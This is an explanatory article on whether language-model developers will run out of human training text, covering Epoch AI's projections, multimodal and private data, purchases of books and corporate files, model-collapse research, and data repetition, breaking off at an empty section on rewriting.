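# Rebuttals to Epoch's data-exhaustion projections: synthetic data, model collapse and other ways around the limit

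## Epoch's projection and the human data it leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of building one, developers show the network an enormous collection of writing and adjust its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) until it is good at predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text the model works in. It is a word or a piece of one, and comes to about 0.8 of an English word. People wrote nearly all of the pretraining text, and most of it comes from the public web.

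Better models have needed more text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a big network on a little text or a small network on a lot, and the best result lies somewhere in between. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is now called "compute-optimal". To get full value from more chips, a developer therefore has to increase both the size of the network and the amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The web grows far more slowly. This is why people talk about a "data wall", a point at which training sets stop growing because human text has run out.

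Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, made the forecast behind most discussion of data exhaustion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and rebuilt it in June 2024. In a summary of the rebuilt version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave an 80% chance that language models would fully use the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also expected developers to get past the limit, which people often overlook when they cite the forecast.

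### How the forecast works

The model needs two quantities: how much text there is, and how fast developers are getting through it.

Villalobos and colleagues made several estimates of how much text exists. They put Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages that underlies most open training sets, at about 130 trillion tokens. They put the indexed web (the part search engines can reach) at about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. To estimate the indexed web, they searched Google for 100 words whose usual frequency they knew and used the number of hits to infer an index of about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and 4 bytes a token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The 510 trillion figure is the median of a simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each input. For the whole web, including text behind logins, they estimated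 how much text internet users upload in a year, scaled it by the number of users in each year, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens.

Drawing on other groups' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text can be used for training without hurting the result. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though each pass helps less than the one before, and the researchers estimate that repetition effectively multiplies the stock two to five times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, which is their estimate of the "effective" stock, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

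These adjustments strongly affect the projected date. In the 2022 version, Epoch counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could beat books and papers as training material, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The projected date moved to 2028 because the definition of usable text had changed.

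The second quantity is the appetite. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found training sets growing 2.4-fold a year (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). They set beside this a projection from computing power. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the compute is C = 6ND. If training is compute-optimal, D = 20N. Substituting for N gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

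D = √(20C / 6)

The text a developer needs grows with the square root of the compute, so fourfold growth in compute calls for a doubling of text. The final projection gives the historical trend and the compute-based one equal weight. It meets the stock in 2028 at the median, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Put that into the formula and it returns about 400 trillion tokens. (Epoch's central figure for the stock wanders between 300 and 400 trillion, which matters less than one might think, for a reason that comes out of the arithmetic.)

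Take the historical trend alone. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth they hold 24 trillion after one year, 58 trillion after two, 138 trillion after three and 332 trillion after four. They pass 300 trillion after log 30 / log 2.4 years, or about 3.9. Now suppose the stock is really k times as large. The date at which 10 × 2.4ᵗ equals 300k is

t = log 30 / log 2.4 + log k / log 2.4

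and the second term is the delay. Doubling the stock buys about 0.8 years. Tripling it buys 1.3, and multiplying it by ten buys 2.6. The rule is crude, since it ignores both the slow growth of the web and the likely slowing of compute, and it will understate delays that run into the 2030s. But it explains why Epoch could be so unsure about the stock and still fairly confident about the decade: the whole tenfold spread from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens is worth only 2.6 years. It is also bad news for anyone hoping to find more text. As long as the appetite keeps multiplying, even a very large discovery is gone quickly.

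The rule also applies when developers need more text. Many "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller network on more text than is compute-optimal because a small network is cheaper to run afterwards. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is m times the optimal 20, the formula becomes D = √(20mC / 6), so the text needed rises by a factor of √m. Overtraining by a factor of 5 multiplies it by 2.2, which by the rule brings exhaustion forward by 0.9 years. A factor of 100 multiplies it by 10 and brings exhaustion forward by 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues give dates of 2027 and 2025 for these cases, against 2028 without overtraining, so the rule approximates their full model well. They put Meta's Llama 3-70B at about ten times the optimal ratio.

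### What Epoch expected at the limit

Epoch forecasts when the text will run out if training sets keep growing as they have. A whole section of its paper explains why training sets might not need to keep growing that way.

Epoch quickly dismissed the idea of paying people to write more text. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, about the scale of Common Crawl, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch thought better ways of selecting data would help modestly.

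Villalobos and colleagues considered model-generated text more promising. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. They called the evidence on training with such text mixed. It had worked where a computer can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games, but Shumailov and colleagues had shown that when each model trains on the previous one's output, the models reflect the original human data less and less accurately. Still, Villalobos and colleagues ranked synthetic data among the best prospects.

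Epoch considered greater data efficiency as another way around the limit. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) a year, and some unknown part of that came from models learning more per token. If that part is large, it could offset the exhaustion of the data stock by itself. Epoch also raised the possibility of models learning from interaction, through users' messages, sensors, or experiments they run in the world. It thought this would eventually be necessary for models to learn things about the world that people don't know.

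A developer with a fixed amount of text can keep enlarging the network. Epoch modelled this for a dataset of 300 trillion tokens and found gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, though achieving them would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Progress would continue at a falling rate for three to six more years before flattening out. Epoch's model therefore doesn't project an abrupt stop in 2028, even without new techniques.

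Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck would probably be overcome. They reasoned that as text grew scarce relative to chips, money would move from buying chips to solving the data problem, and wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed." Financial incentives don't guarantee a solution, however, and the researchers said they did not know which technique would work.

Public accounts of the limit were starker. On the day the revised paper appeared, PBS (2024) reported that AI systems could "soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he called data the fossil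 fuel of AI. But he was predicting the end of only one method. Dastin (2024) reports in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that he then named ways forward, including data that models generate and models that weigh several answers before choosing one, and ended by predicting superintelligence.

Elon Musk went further in a January 2025 interview, saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). His claim is hard to reconcile with estimates of the available data. The largest training sets known in mid-2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held more than thirty times that. Musk's date does match Epoch's 2022 forecast, which counted only 10 trillion tokens as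 good text, but Epoch had abandoned that forecast by the time he spoke. Villalobos told *Nature* that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking, though he acknowledged that he might not hear about it if they were.

Even so, Data Stewards found that the 2026 AI Index Report still cited "peak data" and the projection that data would run out between 2026 and 2032.

### Images, video and sound

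Everything above concerns public text. The web also contains many images and videos, and Epoch's position on these has changed considerably in fifteen months.

In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that there were not enough images and video to prevent a bottleneck. One study suggested that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text, while the encoders that feed images to models commonly used hundreds. To convert images and video into tokens, the team chose a middle value of about 30 for an image or a second of video, which gave 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. By the delay rule, adding both to the indexed web multiplies the stock by about four and delays exhaustion by a little over a year and a half, so their judgment is understandable.

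The paper's video figure seems to contain an error, though. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of video a year, so ten years of video at 30 tokens a second is 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion given in the paper. With that correction, the total for all video is about 4,000 trillion tokens, and images and video together would enlarge the stock more than ninefold.

Two months later, in its report on whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI wrote that such data would plausibly triple what was available, although it now counted less of it than before. It estimated about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. Added to 500 trillion tokens of text, this is closer to a doubling than a tripling. Sound added perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, including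 quality and repetition, Epoch projected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens of all kinds by 2030, a fiftyfold range.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, was published in September 2025. It estimates that multimodal data enlarges the public stock "10x or more", enough for training sets to keep growing until 2030. It also puts the growth of training sets at 2.7-fold a year, a little faster than before. At that pace, a tenfold increase in the stock adds 2.3 years, which is enough to get from 2028 to 2030.

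The conclusion changed from "not enough" to "enough for the decade", but very little of the change came from measuring more video. Most of the uncertainty is in how many tokens an image counts as, which depends largely on the encoder. Chameleon-34B, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image, while other encoders use 32. A model does not learn thirty times as much from the same photograph when it is split into thirty times as many tokens.

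There is little evidence on how much a second of video improves the abilities people care about. Villalobos and colleagues point out that nearly all the useful content of a video may be in the speech. People speak at most four or five tokens a second, so the figure of 30 could be six times too high or more. They cite one study in which training on an even mix of text and other kinds of data improved performance on each, but Epoch AI found too little research on such transfer to draw a firm conclusion. Epoch AI noted that by 2025 models still did worse on questions about pictures than on harder questions in plain text. This gives developers a reason to train on far more visual data in the near term, but it is unclear whether they will continue once the gap closes.

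Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, something like 10¹⁸ tokens, or a thousand times the text on the web. But it is repetitive and noisy, and nobody has shown that a language model can learn anything about language from it. Video has one advantage over text, which is that more of it can be made cheaply. Factories made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times the video now online, though most of it would presumably show very little happening.

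### Private text

The other large reserve is text that people have written but not published. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. To estimate the platform total, they counted the text on a few sites (100 trillion tokens on Facebook, 17 trillion on Twitter, 8 trillion on Instagram), divided each count by the site's share of web traffic, and averaged the results. They expected this estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. They based the messaging estimate on the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020. Email might add several hundred trillion tokens a year, excluding the 90% of emails that they assumed were newsletters and other mass mailings.

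Adding a high estimate of the indexed web brings the total to about three quadrillion tokens. The paper estimates that this would delay the bottleneck by a year and a half, close to the 1.3 years the rule gives for a tripling.

Epoch doubted that developers would ever get that much from private messages and social media posts. Training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would invite lawsuits. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. The text is also split among rival companies, so no single training run could use it all. This last objection applies less to Meta, because the messaging estimate is based on its own apps. But a company would first have to set aside the privacy objection, and it is not obvious why one would take that risk to delay running out of data by so little.

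### What developers have bought

Companies have in fact been buying human text that is not on the open web, and in 2026 the trade became hard to miss.

AI companies turned first to printed books. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese overview from July 2026, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of printed books, cut off the spines, scanned the pages and recycled the paper. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that this was fair use, but that the company had infringed copyright by downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. The ruling made buying printed books the safe option. Anthropic says that it buys through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare books (Fortune, 2026). Reporters at 404 Media found a bookseller with a suspicious order of about 1,000 books and,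 as Willison (2026) recounts, had the seller slip an Apple AirTag into one of them. Their article, *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, traces it to a facility where Amazon scans books for training and destroys them. Not every such story has held up. The database company ISBNdb advertised bulk orders of up to a million books for AI developers, then took the offer down, called it a market test and, as 404 Media reported, denied ever having sold a book for that purpose.

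News publishers have been selling licences since before the 2024 forecast, and some got their deals by suing. The latest case in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, which settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. But news looks like a shrinking source of training text. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, told The Media Copilot (2026) that training is becoming a smaller part of them.

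The newest data trade is in companies' internal files. Google bought those of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for $10 million, outbidding the AI data company Mercor. They included 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) reported that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, code and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a start-up that was being acquired, and that the founder refused. It also reported that the data broker Protege had handled at least $100 million of deals so far in the year, against about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Brokers quote companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). They also tell companies that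 public data is exhausted, though they have a commercial interest in saying so.

Assuming Epoch's average lengths for emails and chat messages, the whole archive in the Spirit purchase comes to about 10 billion tokens. Under the delay rule, adding that to an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would postpone exhaustion by about twenty minutes. If the files were a hundred times longer, the delay would be a day and a half. A million books, at around 140,000 tokens each, would postpone exhaustion by nearly five hours.

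Developers can make this calculation too, so they are presumably not paying for volume. Together, an IT ticket, the chat in which engineers argue over the cause, the email with the fix and the change to the code record a job from start to finish, and the public web has very few such records. Newsroom America relays that Surge AI, another data company, uses such archives to build practice environments for AI agents, and that one firm's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined. A small amount of human data may be very useful for this purpose, but nobody outside the companies can say how useful, because none of them has published a test comparing it with the alternatives.

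The privacy objection that Epoch raised in 2024 has since come up in court and in a legislature. Spirit's flight attendants fought the sale through their union, and a federal judge approved it in November 2026 only after Google agreed to a covenant meant to anonymise the workers' data. Lawmakers in Washington state are now pushing a bill that would forbid the sale of even anonymised workplace records, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

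## Model collapse: what happens when models train on model output

Language models write faster than companies can buy human text, so developers who run short could train on their models' output. The best-known argument against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before. Later models first lost the rare parts of the original data and then, if the chain was long enough, most of its variety. They called this "model collapse".

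### How the errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three sources of error. The main one is sampling, because a finite sample of a model's output misses some of what the model could produce. The second is that a network may be unable to represent the true shape of the data, just as a single bell curve can't fit data with two humps. The third is bias in the training procedure, which would leave some error even with unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity. One round of training on model output may do little harm, but in a chain of models, each inherits the errors of its predecessors and adds new ones.

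Sampling alone can remove rare facts from the training data. Suppose one item in a thousand contains some fact, and a model reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly. If it generates a thousand items, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those items can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way. Over enough generations, this process eliminates every kind of item but one.

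The loss of variety is easiest to see with a bell curve. Draw M numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Their average squared distance from the true mean would be σ², but the sample's mean misses the true one by σ²/M (again squared and on average), and the fit loses that much:

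E[fitted variance] = σ² − σ²/M = (1 − 1/M) σ²

If we draw M numbers from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat, the expected variance after n generations is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ σ². With M = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

Correcting the bias doesn't prevent the variance from collapsing. Shumailov and colleagues use the unbiased estimator, under which the expected variance never changes, and still prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. This is possible because each generation's error multiplies the variance. A variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends up 1% below where it started, so a typical chain drifts downward, while a few chains in which the variance grows enormously keep the average constant. With M = 100, the typical unbiased chain keeps about 36% of its variance after a hundred generations, compared with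 about 13% for the typical maximum-likelihood chain.

The language-model experiment was small. The researchers fine-tuned (trained a little further) OPT-125M, a pretrained Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the tuned model the collection in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training set for the next model, and the process was repeated for nine generations.

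The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as someone guessing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34. When they gave each generation a random 10% of the original data (and ten passes through its training set instead of five), the models got only slightly worse. Both sets of models still did far better than OPT-125M before fine-tuning, so they had learned much of the task from synthetic text. But some of the writing was very bad. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

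The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so discards variety at every step. When they penalised repetition to get more varied text, perplexity doubled, so repetition wasn't the whole problem. A larger limitation is that the experiment fine-tuned an existing model, whereas the worry about the data wall concerns pretraining new ones.

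### Keeping the old data

In these chains, almost all the original data disappears after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers have no reason to throw it away. They compared replacement, in which each generation's output replaces the earlier data, with accumulation, in which the output is added to it.

Their mathematical case is linear regression. A model with d parameters learns from T real examples with noise of variance σ², then labels T new examples (adding fresh noise), and the next model learns from those. Under replacement, earlier work had shown that the test error after n generations is

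σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it is added. Its noise therefore shifts the model only 1/i as far as it would under replacement, and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. After a hundred generations, the squared error has been multiplied by 100 under replacement and by 1.63 under accumulation.

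Accumulation also enlarges the training set, so the researchers tested whether size alone explained the difference. They let the training set grow at the same rate but filled it only with the latest model's output. The error still grew without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations, reaching about five times its starting value after a hundred generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that the total error can stay finite if the synthetic sets grow slightly faster than they did in that test, but keeping the original data requires generating much less synthetic data.

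Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. Under replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation for every model they tried. It rose faster when they sampled text more conservatively, which fits the suspicion about beam search. Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. For image generators trained on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses disappeared.

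Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but in the regression it doesn't improve the model. A developer who stopped after the first generation would have an error of 1 in these units, and one who kept adding synthetic data forever would approach 1.64. A hundred times as much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth. The result eases the worry that the web's growing share of machine text will ruin future models, but it gives little reason to expect synthetic text to make up for missing human text.

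It also assumes that developers can train on everything they have accumulated. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each generation of models on a fixed-size sample from the pool. Performance gradually got worse.

### A floor under the error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. They also study linear regression, but they look at one model trained on a mixture, a fixed fraction p of which is synthetic, and let the mixture grow without limit. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. Given endless data, the model settles on a weighted average of the right rule and the wrong one, and so misses the right one by p times the gap between them. The squared error therefore cannot fall below about

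p²c²

where c² is the average squared gap between the two rules' predictions. Adding more of the same mixture does nothing to lower this floor. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger training sets from helping. The figure is only an illustration, since the theorem has no threshold. The preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gave it as 1%.

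When one example in a thousand is synthetic, the error floor is only a millionth of c². With n clean examples, the error of such a regression is about σ²d/n. If c² is as large as the noise σ², that error doesn't come down to the floor until the model has a million examples per parameter. With 10% synthetic data it takes a hundred examples per parameter, and with 50% it takes four. A language model isn't a linear regression, and these aren't token counts. Still, compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which suggests that synthetic data is a real concern when it makes up half the training set but not when it makes up 0.1%.

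Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data broadly, as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By this definition, human-written forum posts are "synthetic" for a model that will be tested on legal documents. Developers have always mixed such mismatched data into their training sets, and models have kept improving. The theorem covers all mismatched data, so it applies to model output only to the extent that the output is mismatched.

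The two regression results are compatible. As synthetic data accumulates, its share p approaches 1, so the floor approaches c². In that set-up, c² is roughly the error of the model that generated the data, which depends on how many real examples that model learned from. In both analyses, the final model is therefore about as good as the original real data could make it. The two groups disagree about whether it has collapsed because Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that has stopped falling.

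Both also assume that the synthetic data contains only what the generating model had already learned. A developer can break this assumption by having a model rewrite human text, or by discarding bad output with a verifier. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose using the model itself as the verifier. Dohmatob and colleagues did find that some elaborate ways of mixing data reduce the damage, but these require real data to grow at least as fast as the synthetic data, which is impossible for a developer who has run out of real data.

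### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Disagreements like this are common in the field. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern the average error, and count as collapse any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Others concern the data a model produces, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blur distinct categories together, or include things that never occur in reality. The last concerns scaling: a model has collapsed if more data no longer helps it as much as real data would. (Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so this isn't a neutral survey, but the definitions are easy to check.)

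Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. In an earlier study, an image generator trained on a mixture with synthetic images doubled its error by the fifth generation, after which the error levelled off. The study's researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

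Schaeffer and colleagues find the same inconsistency within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as losing rare cases and then variety, but they also prove that, for a bell curve, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. That growth comes from small shifts in the mean at every refit, not from the loss of rare cases, and it depends on the estimator. With the unbiased estimator, the expected squared shifts are all the same size, so their total grows forever, whereas with maximum likelihood each is 1 − 1/M times the last, where M is the sample size, and they add up to only σ², the original variance.

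Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophe in pretraining as developers practise it, because developers keep their old data and improve their filters. They do expect models to lose rare material, though they say nobody knows how much. If each generation's data replaced the last generation's, they estimate that total collapse in the simplest mathematical model would take a number of generations proportional to the size of the dataset. With a quadrillion tokens, humanity could therefore train trillions of models before noticing anything.

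That estimate is a poor guide to rare facts, however. A fact that appears once in a dataset has a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation of replacement and an 84% chance of vanishing within ten. These odds are the same for a thousand items as for a quadrillion, because a fact's survival depends on how many times it appears. The history of an obscure village could be gone after a few generations, while common knowledge is safe practically forever.

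### One real data point, and other results of 2026

In May 2026 several outlets reported a way to prevent model collapse with very little human data. Live Science (2026) wrote that a single human-made data point can prevent it even if all the model's other training data is AI-generated. The result comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of a paper that *Physical Review Letters* published that month. It covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve, the Poisson distribution for counts and a standard physical model of magnets. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* did mention that such models are simpler than chatbots.

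Jangjoo and colleagues show that when one of these models trains only on its own output, the averages that determine its parameters wander at random until they hit a boundary and stay there. At the boundary, the model can produce only a few kinds of output. Adding one real observation to each round of retraining pulls the averages back towards their true values, and for the magnet and the Poisson distribution this is enough to keep them from getting stuck. A prior (a built-in preference for some parameter values) can also keep the magnet's averages from getting stuck, but the one they tried failed for the Poisson distribution.

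A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model is fitted to a Poisson distribution whose true mean is 2, with one real observation per round. Under the paper's formula, the fitted mean varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, however many synthetic observations are added in each round. Two real observations and no synthetic data would give an equally accurate estimate. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical theory allows for. King's College London (2026), where Roudi works, presents the result as a foundation for principles to guide future AI, which is fairer than calling it a cure.

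In practice, models train on one another's output as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. Sources of human data and models that have stopped training have no incoming arrows, so both count as stable. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if and only if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that no stable source reaches. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a second model that trains only on itself. Training partly on human data is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse.

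The average error can also hide damage, as the vanishing glasses suggested. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in fine-tuning on synthetic instructions. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, using a method from educational testing that infers which skills a student has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, the model was better at problems about money and data, which it had already handled well, but worse at algebra and scheduling, where it had been weak. Luo and colleagues call this a "polarization of competence". A model that chooses its own exercises writes too many of the kind it can already do.

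This is easier to fix than the theory suggests. Luo and colleagues generated questions aimed at the weak skills, kept those the model answered inconsistently, and had a stronger model check the answers. Training on this data raised Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average score on four reasoning tests only slightly, from 71.1% to 72.9%, but that was still higher than the 71.9% it reached with human data and the 71.5% it reached with a common method of generating synthetic instructions.

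### The open web

Nobody chooses the mix of human and machine text on the web. In early 2024, OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, about a thousandth of humanity's daily output, according to figures from its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues. Presumably most of that text stayed in private conversations, so that figure is a poor guide to the share of web pages that models write. Those pages are hard to count, and Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track model-written text at scale.

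The error floor gives a rough idea of the risk of training on an unfiltered crawl. Suppose models wrote half of all the text published this year, and this year's text makes up a tenth of a crawl whose older pages are all human. The synthetic share is then 5%, and the floor is 0.25% of c². A developer who trained only on this year's pages would have a synthetic share of 50% and a floor a hundred times higher. The large developers already have copies of the older pages, which dilute the new ones. This dilution weakens each year as more machine text is published, particularly for developers who can train on only part of what they have collected.

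Training on web text is also less risky in one way than the laboratory chains, because people often throw away bad model output before publishing it. With models improving as well, the machine text on the web today should be better than that of 2023. Live Science reports that no deployed AI system has yet suffered model collapse.

Old crawls don't cover recent events, though. A model can learn about 2026 only from text written in 2026 or later, so developers still need either a source free of model output or a good filter. Paying people to write doesn't guarantee human text, because Wu and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers hired to label data have been submitting model output. Buying old printed books has other problems, but developers can be sure that people wrote them.

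## Getting more from the same text: repetition, rewriting and data-efficient training

A developer who has collected all the available clean human text can still train on it more than once. Epoch AI's forecast includes this repetition, which raises its estimate of the effective stock of text by a factor of two to five. Epoch took that factor from the results of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on deliberately limited amounts of text.

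### What repetition is worth

The researchers wanted to know how much fresh text a repeated text can stand in for. If a model goes through U unique tokens once and then R more times, their formula for the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R*, estimated from the experiments at about 15, sets how fast repeats lose their value. For four passes, R is 3 and D′ is U × (1 + 15 × 0.181), or 3.7U, so four passes over a text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. In a direct comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss (its prediction error on unseen text) only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

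Villalobos and colleagues read these results as a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, then cut the top of the range to 5. They reasoned that a 15-fold gain would take a very large and inefficient number of passes, while developers typically make one to four. By the formula, though, a fivefold gain takes fewer than six passes and a tenfold gain about fifteen. The cap reflects what developers did in 2024, when they still had fresh text. Going from a fivefold to a tenfold gain would delay exhaustion by another 0.8 years.

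One flaw in the formula is that it can never predict that another pass does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that it could, because in some of their longest runs the loss began to rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then add a penalty for overfitting, which is what happens when a network memorises its training text instead of learning from it. In its simplest form the penalty is

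P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to experiments. A large network with little text suffers most. This changes the advice for a developer with spare computation. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, their formula recommends 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the four-parameter version of the new one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and theirs won, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3.

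That winning model had 4.4 parameters for every unique token. Llama 3-70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.005. If the simple formula holds so far outside the range of the experiments, the penalty per repeat is nearly a thousand times smaller for Llama. So although overtraining uses up the data stock sooner, it should also make repeating data less harmful.

Newer designs may tolerate less repetition. In a mixture-of-experts network, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so each sub-network sees only part of the text and memorises its share more easily. In a Berkeley lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) says that repetition starts to hurt such models at about two passes, and that all modern frontier models are of this kind. The figure comes from practitioners' experience, not a published experiment. If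 it is right, Epoch's central factor of three should be nearer two, which would bring the projected exhaustion date forward by about half a year.

Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced up to half of the text with Python code and saw no loss on language tasks. Doubling the data with code and then making four passes over it gives eight times the tokens. This helps with a language that has little text, such as Basque, but a developer training on the whole web has presumably used the code already.

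### Rewriting human text

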